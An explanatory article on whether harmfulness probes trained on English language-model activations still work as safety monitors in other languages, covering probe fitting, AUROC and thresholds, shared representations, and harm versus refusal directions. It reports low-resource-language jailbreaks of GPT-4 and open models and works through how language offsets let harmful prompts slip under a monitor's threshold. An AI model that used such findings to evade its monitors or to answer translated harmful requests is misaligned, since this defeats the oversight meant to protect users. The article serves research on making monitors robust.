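# Do harmfulness probes trained on English work in other languages?

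## What an English-trained harmfulness probe is and what transfer means

A harmfulness probe is a small classifier that uses only a language model's internal activations to estimate whether a request is harmful. Developers use these probes as monitors. If the estimate is high, the system can block the request or send it to a slower, more careful check. Most harmfulness probes are trained on English prompts, but the models they monitor receive requests in dozens of languages. Cross-lingual transfer means that a probe trained only on English examples still works on requests in other languages, such as Spanish or Amharic.

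Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training) than in English. In an early demonstration, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated 520 harmful English instructions with Google Translate, sent them to OpenAI's GPT-4 and translated the replies back. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the instructions in English and about half of them in Zulu. For 79% of the instructions, it gave a usable harmful answer in at least one of four low-resource languages, which is the more worrying figure if an attacker can try several languages. Bad machine translation probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with prompts that native speakers had translated. GPT-4 gave unsafe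 answers to 3.6% of those prompts in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones.

Those models are from 2023. More recently, *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. These models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. None of these measurements covers the largest current models.

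When a model answers a harmful request in Zulu, it may not have internally represented the request as harmful, or it may have done so and still not refused. The answer alone doesn't show which happened. A probe can detect the internal representation even when the model doesn't act on it, but it can't help if the representation is missing.

Probes also add little computation. Checking every request with a second, comparably capable model can double the cost of serving, whereas a probe uses activations that the monitored model has already computed while processing the prompt (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*). Google DeepMind has put misuse probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*) built a safeguard in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes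 only the suspicious ones to a heavier classifier. Both systems target narrow domains (cyberattacks at Google; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at Anthropic) rather than harm in general. A few hundred labelled examples are enough to train a probe, according to Tsatsos (2026, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). Labelling a few hundred harmful prompts in each of fifty languages would take far more work, so the hope is that the English ones will be enough.

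### From text to activations

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words or single characters. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an output from the current vector and information from earlier tokens, then adds that output to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is called an activation.

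For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba used in several multilingual studies, has 28 layers, and each activation is a vector of 3,584 numbers. A 20-token request therefore produces 560 activations, one per token per layer, before the model starts its reply, and the simplest probes use only one of them.

Probes usually read the last token of the prompt, because each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so only the last can reflect the whole request. Tsatsos instead averages over the last eight tokens. Kramár and colleagues compare several ways of combining all the tokens, because a short harmful passage in a very long prompt can disappear in an average. The choice of layer is also open, and it affects what a probe can separate, since early layers mostly represent surface features of the text.

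### Building the probe in English

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, follow the English-only recipe about as plainly as anyone, so their version will serve as the template. They begin with 200 harmful and 250 harmless English prompts. They wrap each prompt in the format that the chat model expects, run the model over it once and record the activation of the last prompt token at every layer. Then, for each layer, they fit a logistic regression:

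p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation, w is a vector of weights, one for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant offset. The dot product w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The harmfulness score is w · h + b. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps this score to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability of harm. Fitting means adjusting w and b until p is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones.

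With 450 examples and 3,584 weights, many choices of w would separate the training prompts perfectly but be useless on new ones. Balani and Panda therefore rescale each coordinate to a common spread and penalise large weights. They also judge each layer by cross-validation, fitting the probe on four fifths of the English prompts, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and rotating until every prompt has been scored. They then use the layer that does best on English for every other language.

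A simpler construction needs no fitting at all. Take the mean activation of the harmful prompts, μ_H, and the mean activation of the harmless ones, μ_N, and subtract:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Dividing the difference by its length gives a vector v of length one, the harmfulness direction, and the score of a new prompt is h · v. Aziz and colleagues mainly use this version, which leaves less room for overfitting than logistic regression but ignores how widely the prompts scatter in each coordinate. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, perform the same subtraction after dropping harmful prompts that the model shows no sign of refusing, but they call the result a refusal direction. The subtraction alone doesn't show whether harm and refusal are one direction or two.

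Transfer means testing the English probe on another language without changing it. Balani and Panda translate their prompts into nine languages, run the translations through the same model, and apply the English weights and offset to the activations at the layer chosen using English data. This is called "zero-shot" because the probe is fitted without any examples in the new language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses the same design with an English logistic probe at each layer.

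Not all results described as transfer are this strict. Aziz and colleagues compute their main direction from pooled data in ten high-resource languages, so a good score on Swahili shows transfer, but a good score on Spanish, which is one of the ten, does not. Tsatsos uses "transfer" to mean applying a probe from one model to that model's successor, with the same prompts.

### A worked example in two dimensions

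Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers each. The activations average (0, 1) on harmless English prompts and (3, 5) on harmful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so dividing by the length gives a harmfulness direction of (0.6, 0.8).

Projected onto this direction, the harmless mean scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, and the harmful mean scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. A natural threshold is the midpoint, 3.3. A new request with activation (2, 3) scores 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6, so the probe flags it. In the logistic form, with w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −3.3, the same request gets p = σ(0.3), or about 0.57, which is only slightly above the cutoff of 0.5.

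The score depends only on an activation's position along the harmfulness direction. The activation (6, 0) lies far from (2, 3) but also scores 3.6, because the step between them is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). In principle, then, translating a request could move its activation a long way without changing its score. The score changes only if the language offset has a component along the harmfulness direction.

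### Ranking well and flagging correctly

The main result reported for a probe is usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1.0 means that every harmful prompt scores above every harmless one, and 0.5 is chance. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes but limits what we can conclude from it about a monitor.

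A monitor flags a prompt when the probe's score is above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful prompts it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both, so researchers often set the threshold to give a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%, and report the true-positive rate at that threshold.

The limit is this strict because harmful requests are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, a monitor with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Developers of working systems therefore start by deciding how many false alarms to accept. Cunningham and colleagues calibrated several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

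A classifier can have a high AUROC and still detect few harmful prompts when its threshold allows few false positives. Balani and Panda cite a measurement by Llorente-Saguer (2026) of ShieldGemma-9B, a safety classifier with an overall AUROC of 0.939. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detects 30.4% of the harmful prompts. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, so the few harmless prompts with the highest scores have little effect on it, but they set the threshold.

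A probe can also fail in a new language when it ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one but its threshold is in the wrong place. Suppose that translating six test prompts into another language subtracts 2 from both coordinates of every activation in the two-dimensional model. Each score then falls by 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8.

| Prompt | English activation | English score | Translated activation | Translated score |
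|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (4, 4) | 5.6 | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Harmful B | (3, 4) | 5.0 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| Harmful C | (2, 3) | 3.6 | (0, 1) | 0.8 |
| Harmless D | (1, 2) | 2.2 | (−1, 0) | −0.6 |
| Harmless E | (0, 2) | 1.6 | (−2, 0) | −1.2 |
| Harmless F | (1, 0) | 0.6 | (−1, −2) | −2.2 |

In English, the probe's AUROC is 1.0, and the threshold of 3.3 flags all three harmful prompts and no harmless ones. In the other language, AUROC is still 1.0 because every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, but no prompt reaches 3.3, so the monitor flags none of the harmful prompts. The translated version of prompt C is exactly at (0, 1), the mean of the harmless English prompts.

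A new threshold for the translated prompts, anywhere between −0.6 and 0.8, would fix this completely, provided that the operator knows which language a request is in and has a few labelled examples in that language. A single threshold for both languages would have to be below 0.8 to catch translated prompt C, and it would then also flag two harmless English prompts. The AUROC is 1.0 for each language separately but about 0.93 when all twelve scores are pooled. It therefore matters whether a study reports AUROC per language or for the pooled scores, because the per-language figure makes the probe look better.

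The same goes for a true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. Researchers can set the threshold separately on harmless prompts in each language, or set it once on harmless English prompts and use it for every language. Only the second procedure measures how a monitor with a single English threshold would handle a request in Telugu.

Rewording prompts can also make a threshold unreliable. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets the threshold on clean harmless prompts, so that a monitor flags no more of them than the model itself refuses, a median of 1%. With that threshold, the monitors seem to do well on reworded prompts, and one probe flags 72% to 79% of the harmful prompts that the model had answered. But the monitors' advantage over the model's own refusals disappears when the threshold is set to allow only as many false alarms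 on the reworded prompts as those refusals produce. A claim that a probe catches what refusals miss therefore needs to state the false-positive rate and the prompts used to measure it.

*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) raises a problem for tests that use matched pairs, each made of a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. Suppose a probe gives the harmful request a 5 and the harmless one a 4 in one pair, and a 3 and a 2 in another. The probe scores the harmful request higher in both pairs, but no single threshold separates the harmful requests from the harmless ones, because the harmless 4 is above the harmful 3. AUROC over all four requests is therefore only 0.75.

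### Which languages count as low-resource

Researchers nearly always group transfer results by whether a language is high-, mid- or low-resource, based on how much text is available for training. Developers rarely publish the language mix of their training data, so researchers use different stand-ins for it.

Deng and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues go by a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public scrape of the web. Above 1% is high-resource, 0.1% to 1% is medium, and below 0.1% is low. Balani and Panda take their tiers from classifications of the training data of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages. Yong and colleagues use an older taxonomy that also counts labelled datasets. The same language can move a whole tier between studies. (A dash means that the language is not in the study's main set.)

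| Language | Yong and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Aziz and colleagues | Balani and Panda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin/Chinese | high | high | high | high |
| Arabic | high | medium | medium | medium |
| Hindi | high | – | medium | medium |
| Vietnamese | – | high | – | medium |
| Bengali | medium | low | – | – |
| Swahili | – | low | low | low |

Papers define "low-resource" differently, so an average for "low-resource languages" depends on the definition, and it is safer to compare papers language by language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) disputes the claim by Wang and colleagues that refusal directions are universal, noting that only one of their 14 languages, Yoruba, is low-resource by standard criteria. Wang and colleagues list Polish among their mid- and low-resource languages, while Aziz and colleagues class it as high-resource.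 Resource tiers also don't track the number of speakers. Bengali has about 285 million native speakers but makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl.

### The shared datasets

Four collections of prompts recur throughout this literature.

- AdvBench, from *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), supplies about 500 harmful instructions in English and no harmless ones.
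- Alpaca is a set of ordinary English instructions, such as a request for tips on staying healthy, and serves as the harmless side.
- PolyRefuse, from Wang and colleagues, has both sides: harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar sets, harmless prompts from Alpaca, all put into 13 further languages by Google Translate. Aziz and colleagues extended it to 23 languages in the same way.
- MultiJail, from Deng and colleagues, consists of 315 harmful English prompts with translations by native speakers into nine languages, and has no harmless prompts.

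The harmless prompts deserve as much attention as the harmful ones because AUROC and the false-positive rate depend on both. Alpaca instructions are easy negatives because they differ from AdvBench instructions in topic and phrasing as well as in harm. Hard negatives, which are harmless requests worded like harmful ones, are a much harder test.

MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, so Aziz and colleagues pair them with harmless PolyRefuse prompts in the same language to compute an AUROC. People translated the MultiJail prompts, which is a real improvement over using machine translation throughout. But the harmless prompts come from Google Translate, so a classifier could conceivably use the difference in style to tell the two sets apart, particularly in languages that Google Translate handles badly.

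## Shared representations in the middle layers and why a linear probe can cross languages

An English-trained probe can work on a Spanish request only if the model's activations for that request resemble those for its English translation in the way the probe measures. There is good evidence that they do, at least in some layers. The usual account has three stages. Early layers assemble tokens into the words and phrases of the input language, middle layers work with meanings that are largely shared across languages, and late layers turn the result into words of the output language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) still summarises the field as finding shared computation in the middle and language-specific structure at both ends. Some newer results do not fit this account well, especially its first stage.

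### Reading words out of the middle layers

The three-stage picture draws heavily on *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024), which studied Meta's Llama-2 models. Meta trained these on text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The paper's main tool was the logit lens. A language model normally predicts the next token by comparing its final activation with one stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. The logit lens makes the same comparison at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers, to show which token the activation is closest to at that point.

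This can reveal a language only if the next word is obvious and belongs to just one language. In one task, the prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then the French word "fleur", and leaves the Chinese blank. In another, the model has to repeat a Chinese word, and in a third, it has to fill in the word missing from a sentence. Wendler and colleagues chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could track the probability of both versions from layer to layer.

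In the largest, 80-layer model, neither the English word "flower" nor its Chinese equivalent had noticeable probability in layers 1 to 40, where the predictions were close to uniform over the vocabulary. In layers 41 to 70, the lens gave the English word a higher probability than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. The same sequence appeared in the smaller Llama-2 models and with German, French and Russian. The English phase was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word.

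In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) found the same thing with ordinary text. They gave Llama-3 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia, each cut off before some word. From about layer 17 to layer 31, the activations were closer to the English translation of the next word than to the Chinese word itself. In Baichuan-2, which was trained mostly on Chinese, the middle-layer activations were closer to Chinese even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training data is more balanced, had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning.

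The logit lens detects only the part of an activation that points towards output words. Wendler and colleagues found that the size of this part, relative to its size in the word vectors, stayed at around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to about 30%. The lens therefore misses most of a middle-layer activation, but a probe can use all of it.

### Comparing and swapping activations

Whole activations can also be compared directly, usually by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations through four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and compared each pair's last-token activations at every layer. Because unrelated sentences can also have similar activations, they subtracted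 the average similarity of mismatched pairs. The remaining similarity was highest in the middle layers, even in BLOOM, so a model can give translations similar activations without passing through a dominant language that the logit lens can detect.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model uses the shared part of its representations, which similarity alone doesn't show. They used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another and watching how the output changes. Llama-2 7B had to translate a word such as "book" from German into Italian in one run, and a word such as "lemon" from French into Chinese in the other. They copied the last-token activation from the first run into the second, one layer at a time.

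| Layer of the copied activation | What the second run then produced |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese, as if nothing had changed |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 16 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

The model had therefore determined the output language a few layers before the concept, and the copied activation could change the language without changing the concept. But this alone doesn't show that the model translates from a concept of a book shared across languages, because it might have a specifically German concept and a separate procedure for translating German into Italian.

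To decide between these, Dumas and colleagues took the activations for "book" from five prompts with different input languages (German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian), averaged them, and put the average in place of "lemon" in the French-to-Chinese prompt. If each activation is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_i, the average over k languages is:

(1/k) Σ (z_C + z_i) = z_C + (1/k) Σ z_i

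Averaging a model's activations for a concept across languages preserves the concept and blurs only the language. The model gave the Chinese word for "book" a higher probability with this average than with the activation from a single prompt. If concept and language were inseparable, the model shouldn't have been able to translate from the average. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't help, so averaging alone doesn't explain the gain. Dumas and colleagues saw the same improvement in Llama-2 70B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 7B and Aya 23 8B.

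These experiments use simple concepts, many of them concrete, whereas harmfulness is a property of a whole request. A steering experiment by Wu and colleagues is more relevant to harmfulness probes. They subtracted Llama-3's activation for "Bad" from its activation for "Good" and added the difference to its activations at the start of Spanish and Chinese texts, which the model then continued. The English difference changed the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as a difference computed from Spanish or Chinese words. A harmfulness direction is also a difference between activations computed in English, so this result is encouraging, although sentiment is not harm and neither Spanish nor Chinese is low-resource.

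### English as the pivot, or concepts tied to no language

These results may mean that the model in effect translates its input into English, works in English and translates back at the end. Alternatively, the middle layers may hold concepts that aren't specific to any language and lie closer to English words only because English dominated the training text. Wendler and colleagues lean towards the second reading, but later authors disagree about which one the results support. *LinguaMap* (2026) cites them as evidence that Llama-2 reasons in an English-based space, while *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) cites them as evidence for language-agnostic concepts.

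Results from Baichuan-2 and BLOOM suggest that English itself isn't essential. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) also associates more balanced training with less English dominance inside the model. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares models trained separately, each on a single language. Their activations for parallel sentences still had a similar enough geometry to be aligned, which can't be the result of pivoting through another language because each model had seen only one. Alignment was better with more data, larger models or more closely related languages.

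This last result is weaker support for probe transfer than it may appear, because aligning two models requires fitting a map from one model's coordinates to the other's. A zero-shot probe has no such map, so it works only if the model already represents both languages in the same coordinates. Wu and colleagues tested for this by comparing activations within a single model.

For a probe, the choice between the two readings matters less than whether the middle layers still encode the request's language. They do, in a form that is easy to read, alongside whatever meaning the languages share. If the model instead translated a Spanish request completely into English, its activation would match the English version's, and the English threshold would need no adjustment. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear classifiers to identify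 which of five languages a sentence was in, using its last-token activation at each layer of six models. Averaged over layers, accuracy was between 85.5% and 96.2% depending on the model, compared with 20% for chance (the paper's headline figure of 99.8% is higher than any of these averages).

### Where newer models fit the picture less well

In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) found much less sharing than one might expect from the three-stage account. They grouped token activations into clusters, which they treat as concepts, and measured how much the clusters for an English sentence overlap with those for its Mandarin translation. As a baseline, they shuffled the translations. Across 5,000 sentence pairs, the overlap above baseline was practically zero for GPT-2, 0.024 for Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.039 and 0.049 for three Qwen3 models, on a scale where 1 would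 mean complete overlap. GPT-2 was trained mostly on English, so the result also suggests that a shared space depends on a model's training data.

The sharing also peaked early, at layer 2 in Llama and at layers 7, 8 and 10 in the Qwen3 models, the largest of which has 64 layers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that early layers handle only the surface language. The measure may partly explain the early peak, because it pools every token in a sentence, whereas Wu and colleagues used only the last. Individual words could match in early layers, before the last token represents the meaning of the whole sentence. Specht and colleagues also mention punctuation and sentence structure as possible sources of overlap. The early peak is therefore poor evidence for putting a last-token harmfulness probe at layer 8, but it makes a sharp boundary between the first two stages less likely.

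Later studies better support the claim that models return to a particular language in their late layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) finds that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, the average activations of different languages grow apart with depth and are most distinct in layers 22 to 32. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including recent ones from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families, on questions that mix two languages. The activations' bias towards one of the two languages was small in the early layers and strongest in the last 30% of layers.

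*Double Trouble* (2026) reports that adding a second language to a small model's training data shifts the positions of English concepts, with the largest average change in the middle layers. An English probe accounts for this shift because it is trained on the finished model's English activations. But even if the two languages share a space, the second language's concepts may not end up in exactly the same positions as the English ones.

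### What a linear probe needs

The split into a concept part and a language part suggests a simple model of when an English probe will transfer. Write the activation of a request x in some language as:

h = m + a c(x) u + ε

The vector m is the language offset, which is the same for every request in that language. The number c(x) measures how harmful the request is, and a translation has the same c(x) as its original. The unit vector u is the language's harm direction, and the language's signal strength a is how far a given amount of harm moves the activation. The noise ε covers everything else, such as topic and phrasing.

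*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) measures a language's offset by averaging a layer's activations over texts in that language and subtracting the average over translations of the same texts in all the languages. Because the texts mean the same thing, the content should largely cancel. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) instead takes the mean difference in activations between English texts and their translations, which gives the displacement from English directly.

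Putting h into the probe's formula gives the harmfulness score:

w · h + b = (w · m + b) + a c(x)(w · u) + w · ε

Zero-shot transfer keeps w and b at their English values, but m, a and u can all differ in another language, and each difference can make the probe fail in a different way.

A changed offset moves every score in the language by the same amount, so only the threshold is wrong, as with the six translated prompts earlier. In the two-dimensional example, the English probe flagged the request at (2, 3) with a score of 3.6. A displacement of (−1, 0) moves that request to (1, 3), where it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0. This is below the threshold of 3.3, so the probe misses it.

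If an offset had nothing to do with harm, its component along w would be small, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. For activations with 3,584 coordinates, as in Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 1/√3584, or 0.017. An offset unrelated to harm would then typically shift the score of a probe with unit-length weights by about 1/60 of the offset's length. But offsets aren't random vectors, and high accuracy at identifying languages shows only that m differs between languages, not whether the difference lies along w.

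A smaller signal strength a instead moves the harmful scores towards the harmless ones. In the example, English harm moves the average activation by 5 along (0.6, 0.8), from (0, 1) to (3, 5). If a is halved, the harmful mean is at (1.5, 3) and its score is 3.3, equal to the threshold, while the harmless mean still scores 0.8. Lowering the threshold would catch more harmful requests but also cause more false alarms, because the gap between the means has shrunk and the noise hasn't.

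Finally, the harm direction u may rotate. If w has length one, w · u is the cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the language's harm direction. Suppose harm in the new language moves activations by 5 along (1, 0) instead. The harmful mean is then at (5, 1), as far from the harmless mean as in English, but it scores only 3.8, and the gap between the two means' scores falls from 5 to 3. If the two directions were at right angles, the gap would be zero, however strongly the model represented harm.

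To turn these gaps into AUROCs, suppose that the scores in each group are normally distributed around their mean with standard deviation σ. The AUROC is then Φ(gap / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 2.5, and the same amount of noise in every direction, the example gives:

| Change from English | Harmless mean score | Harmful mean score | AUROC of the English probe | AUROC after refitting |
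|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Offset moves by (−1, 0) | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Signal strength halves | 0.8 | 3.3 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Harm direction turns to (1, 0) | 0.8 | 3.8 | 0.80 | 0.92 |

"Refitting" here means training a new probe on labelled examples in the other language. It helps explain a low AUROC from the English probe, which could mean either that the signal is weak or that it lies in a different direction. If the refitted probe does much better, the direction is probably different. If it does no better despite having enough examples, the model's representation of harm in that language is probably weak at that layer, and adjusting the English probe won't help.

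The decomposition is a simplified model that assumes harm moves activations along one line in each language and that the offset is the same for all requests. A real language can differ from English in all three respects at once, and extra noise would look just like a smaller a. Because w comes from a finite set of English prompts, it may also partly track the topics and wording that set those harmful prompts apart.

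Subject to these reservations, the averaging experiment suggests that concept and language parts add up, roughly, for simple words. The steering experiment suggests that at least one direction, for sentiment, keeps much of its effect in Spanish and Chinese. Neither experiment measures the signal strength a for harm in Amharic or Zulu, because Dumas and colleagues and Wu and colleagues tested mostly widely written languages.

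### Choosing a layer without harm labels

The offset, signal strength and harm direction all vary from layer to layer, so a probe's transfer depends on where it reads. The obvious way to choose a layer is to try them all on labelled harmful prompts in the target language, but such labels are exactly what the English-only approach is meant to avoid. Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, instead choose a layer using ordinary sentences and their translations. They define a Universality Score, or U-Score, for each layer:

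U = (1/N) Σ_i cos(e_i, l_i) − (1/(N(N − 1))) Σ_{i≠j} cos(e_i, l_j)

Here e_i is the activation for the i-th of N English sentences, averaged over its tokens, and l_i is the same for its translation. The first term is the mean cosine similarity of translation pairs, and the second is the mean for mismatched pairs. Suppose these means are 0.85 and 0.65 at one layer, and 0.99 and 0.98 at another. The first layer has a U-Score of 0.20 and the second only 0.01, because at the second layer unrelated sentences are nearly as similar as translations.

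Verma and colleagues computed the score for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct using sentences in 53 natural languages from Flores-200, a public collection of translated text. They also encoded the sentences in 20 ciphers, such as base64 and alphabets shifted by a few letters. For natural languages, the averaged curve peaks at layer 57 of 81, about 70% of the way through. This is later than the middle, but within the range where Wendler and colleagues found English words in Llama-2 70B, which has the same depth. The curve for ciphers stays much lower, so no layer represents an encoded sentence and its plain English version as similarly as it does two translations.

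To check the U-Score, Verma and colleagues trained harmfulness classifiers at four layers and tested them on four sets of toxic and harmless text. Average accuracy was 73.4% at layer 57, against 68.3% at layer 75, 64.4% at layer 10 and 59.1% at the last layer. This is some evidence for the U-Score, but it doesn't show how well the score would work for an English-only linear probe, because the classifiers were small neural networks trained on data from half of the languages. They also tested no layer between 10 and 57, so a layer in the forties might have done as well or better.

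The U-Score can miss a constant offset between two languages' activations. Adding the same vector to every Swahili activation changes the average dot products of matching and mismatched pairs equally, so subtracting one average from the other cancels the change, except for the offset's effect on vector lengths. A layer can therefore have the best U-Score even if an offset moves every Swahili harmfulness score below the English threshold. The U-Score also measures agreement in overall meaning. Harm is a small part of the meaning of everyday sentences, so the harmfulness direction could differ between languages without changing the U-Score much.

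Balani and Panda choose the layer where the probe does best on held-out English prompts. That criterion depends only on the signal strength, harm direction and noise in English. It would favour a late layer that separates harmful from harmless English prompts well, even if the separation relies on something specific to English. For example, by the last layers the final prompt token's activation is turning into a prediction of the reply's first word, so a probe could score well in English by detecting that the model is about to begin an English refusal. That probe could fail in Swahili, where a refusal begins with a different word and the model may not refuse at all.

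English results may also fail to distinguish between layers. If the probe separates the English prompts perfectly at ten layers, chance differences in the sample will determine which layer is chosen, although the ten could transfer very differently. One could use the U-Score to discard layers where translations have little in common, then choose among the rest by English performance. This requires only English harm labels, but it doesn't detect a shifted threshold, so one would still need some prompts in each target language to see where the scores fall.

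## Harm directions in different languages, and why detecting harm is not refusing

A probe that detects upcoming refusals instead of harm can do well in English, but it misses the harmful requests that the model answers, which are the ones a monitor most needs to catch.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that the signals for harmfulness and refusal are strongest at different tokens. The chat format adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to close the user's turn and open the model's. The last token of the request and the last of these added tokens can both draw on the whole request, so either could carry information about harm. Zhao and colleagues compared these two positions in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

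Without the format tokens, the refusal rate on AdvBench prompts fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3.

At each of the two tokens, Zhao and colleagues then separately averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless prompts that it answered, which gave them a harmful centre and a harmless centre. They checked which centre was closer to the prompts that the model had handled wrongly, which were harmful prompts that it answered and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle options" (a trading strategy). At the last request token, the answered harmful prompts were mostly closer to the harmful centre, and the refused harmless prompts to the harmless one. At the last format token the pattern was reversed, so activations there grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or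 answer.

Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the last request token and a refusal direction at the last format token. In Llama 2, the cosine between them averaged about 0.1. This is weak evidence that they are distinct, because directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. A steering experiment gives better evidence. After each prompt, they asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the prompt could cause harm. For harmless prompts, pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from the correct "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is also a typical refusal word. The two directions therefore have different effects, although either can make the model refuse an ordinary harmless request.

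Zhao and colleagues used their harmfulness centres to detect whether a model internally represents a prompt as harmful, and ran this detector on harmful prompts that each model had answered. It flagged 93.9% of them in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Some of the misses may come from the detector's threshold, which they fixed at zero without tuning. Still, these figures don't support the stronger claim that models nearly always represent such prompts as harmful and merely fail to refuse them. The experiments used only English prompts and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues call their work an "existence proof".

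For a cross-lingual probe, the choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer. A probe on the last format token may partly detect refusal. If so, it would miss a harmful Zulu request that the model answers, because the refusal signal would be missing. Using the last request token partly avoids this problem, but that token varies between languages. It may be a verb ending in one and a question mark in another, whereas the format tokens stay the same.

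### Parallel directions with less distinct clusters

Wang and colleagues computed a difference vector (harmful mean minus harmless mean) at the format tokens for each of 14 languages, then measured the cosine between these vectors. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors were roughly parallel, most closely around layer 12. Intervening on a refusal direction taken from one language in which the model reliably refuses also changed refusal in the others, so the similarity is more than a geometric coincidence.

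If the directions are parallel, why does the model refuse less reliably outside English? Wang and colleagues' explanation is that harmful and harmless prompts form less distinct clusters. They measured this with the silhouette score. For one prompt, let A be its average distance to the other prompts in its own cluster and B its average distance to the prompts in the other cluster. The prompt's score is:

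s = (B − A) / max(A, B)

A score near 1 means that the prompt is much closer to its own cluster than to the other, and 0 means that it is equally close to both. The table below shows the average score over prompts, and its last column shows the share of harmful prompts that Llama answered.

| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Harmful prompts Llama answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
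| English | 0.496 | 0.389 | 0.306 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.218 | 0.241 | 0.288 | 3.5% |
| Thai | 0.241 | 0.214 | 0.276 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.283 | 11.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.317 | 0.288 | 0.230 | 82.9% |

English has the highest score in every model, but the scores don't predict refusal well among the other languages. Yoruba has the second-highest score in Llama, yet the model answered 82.9% of harmful Yoruba prompts and only 3.5% of German ones.

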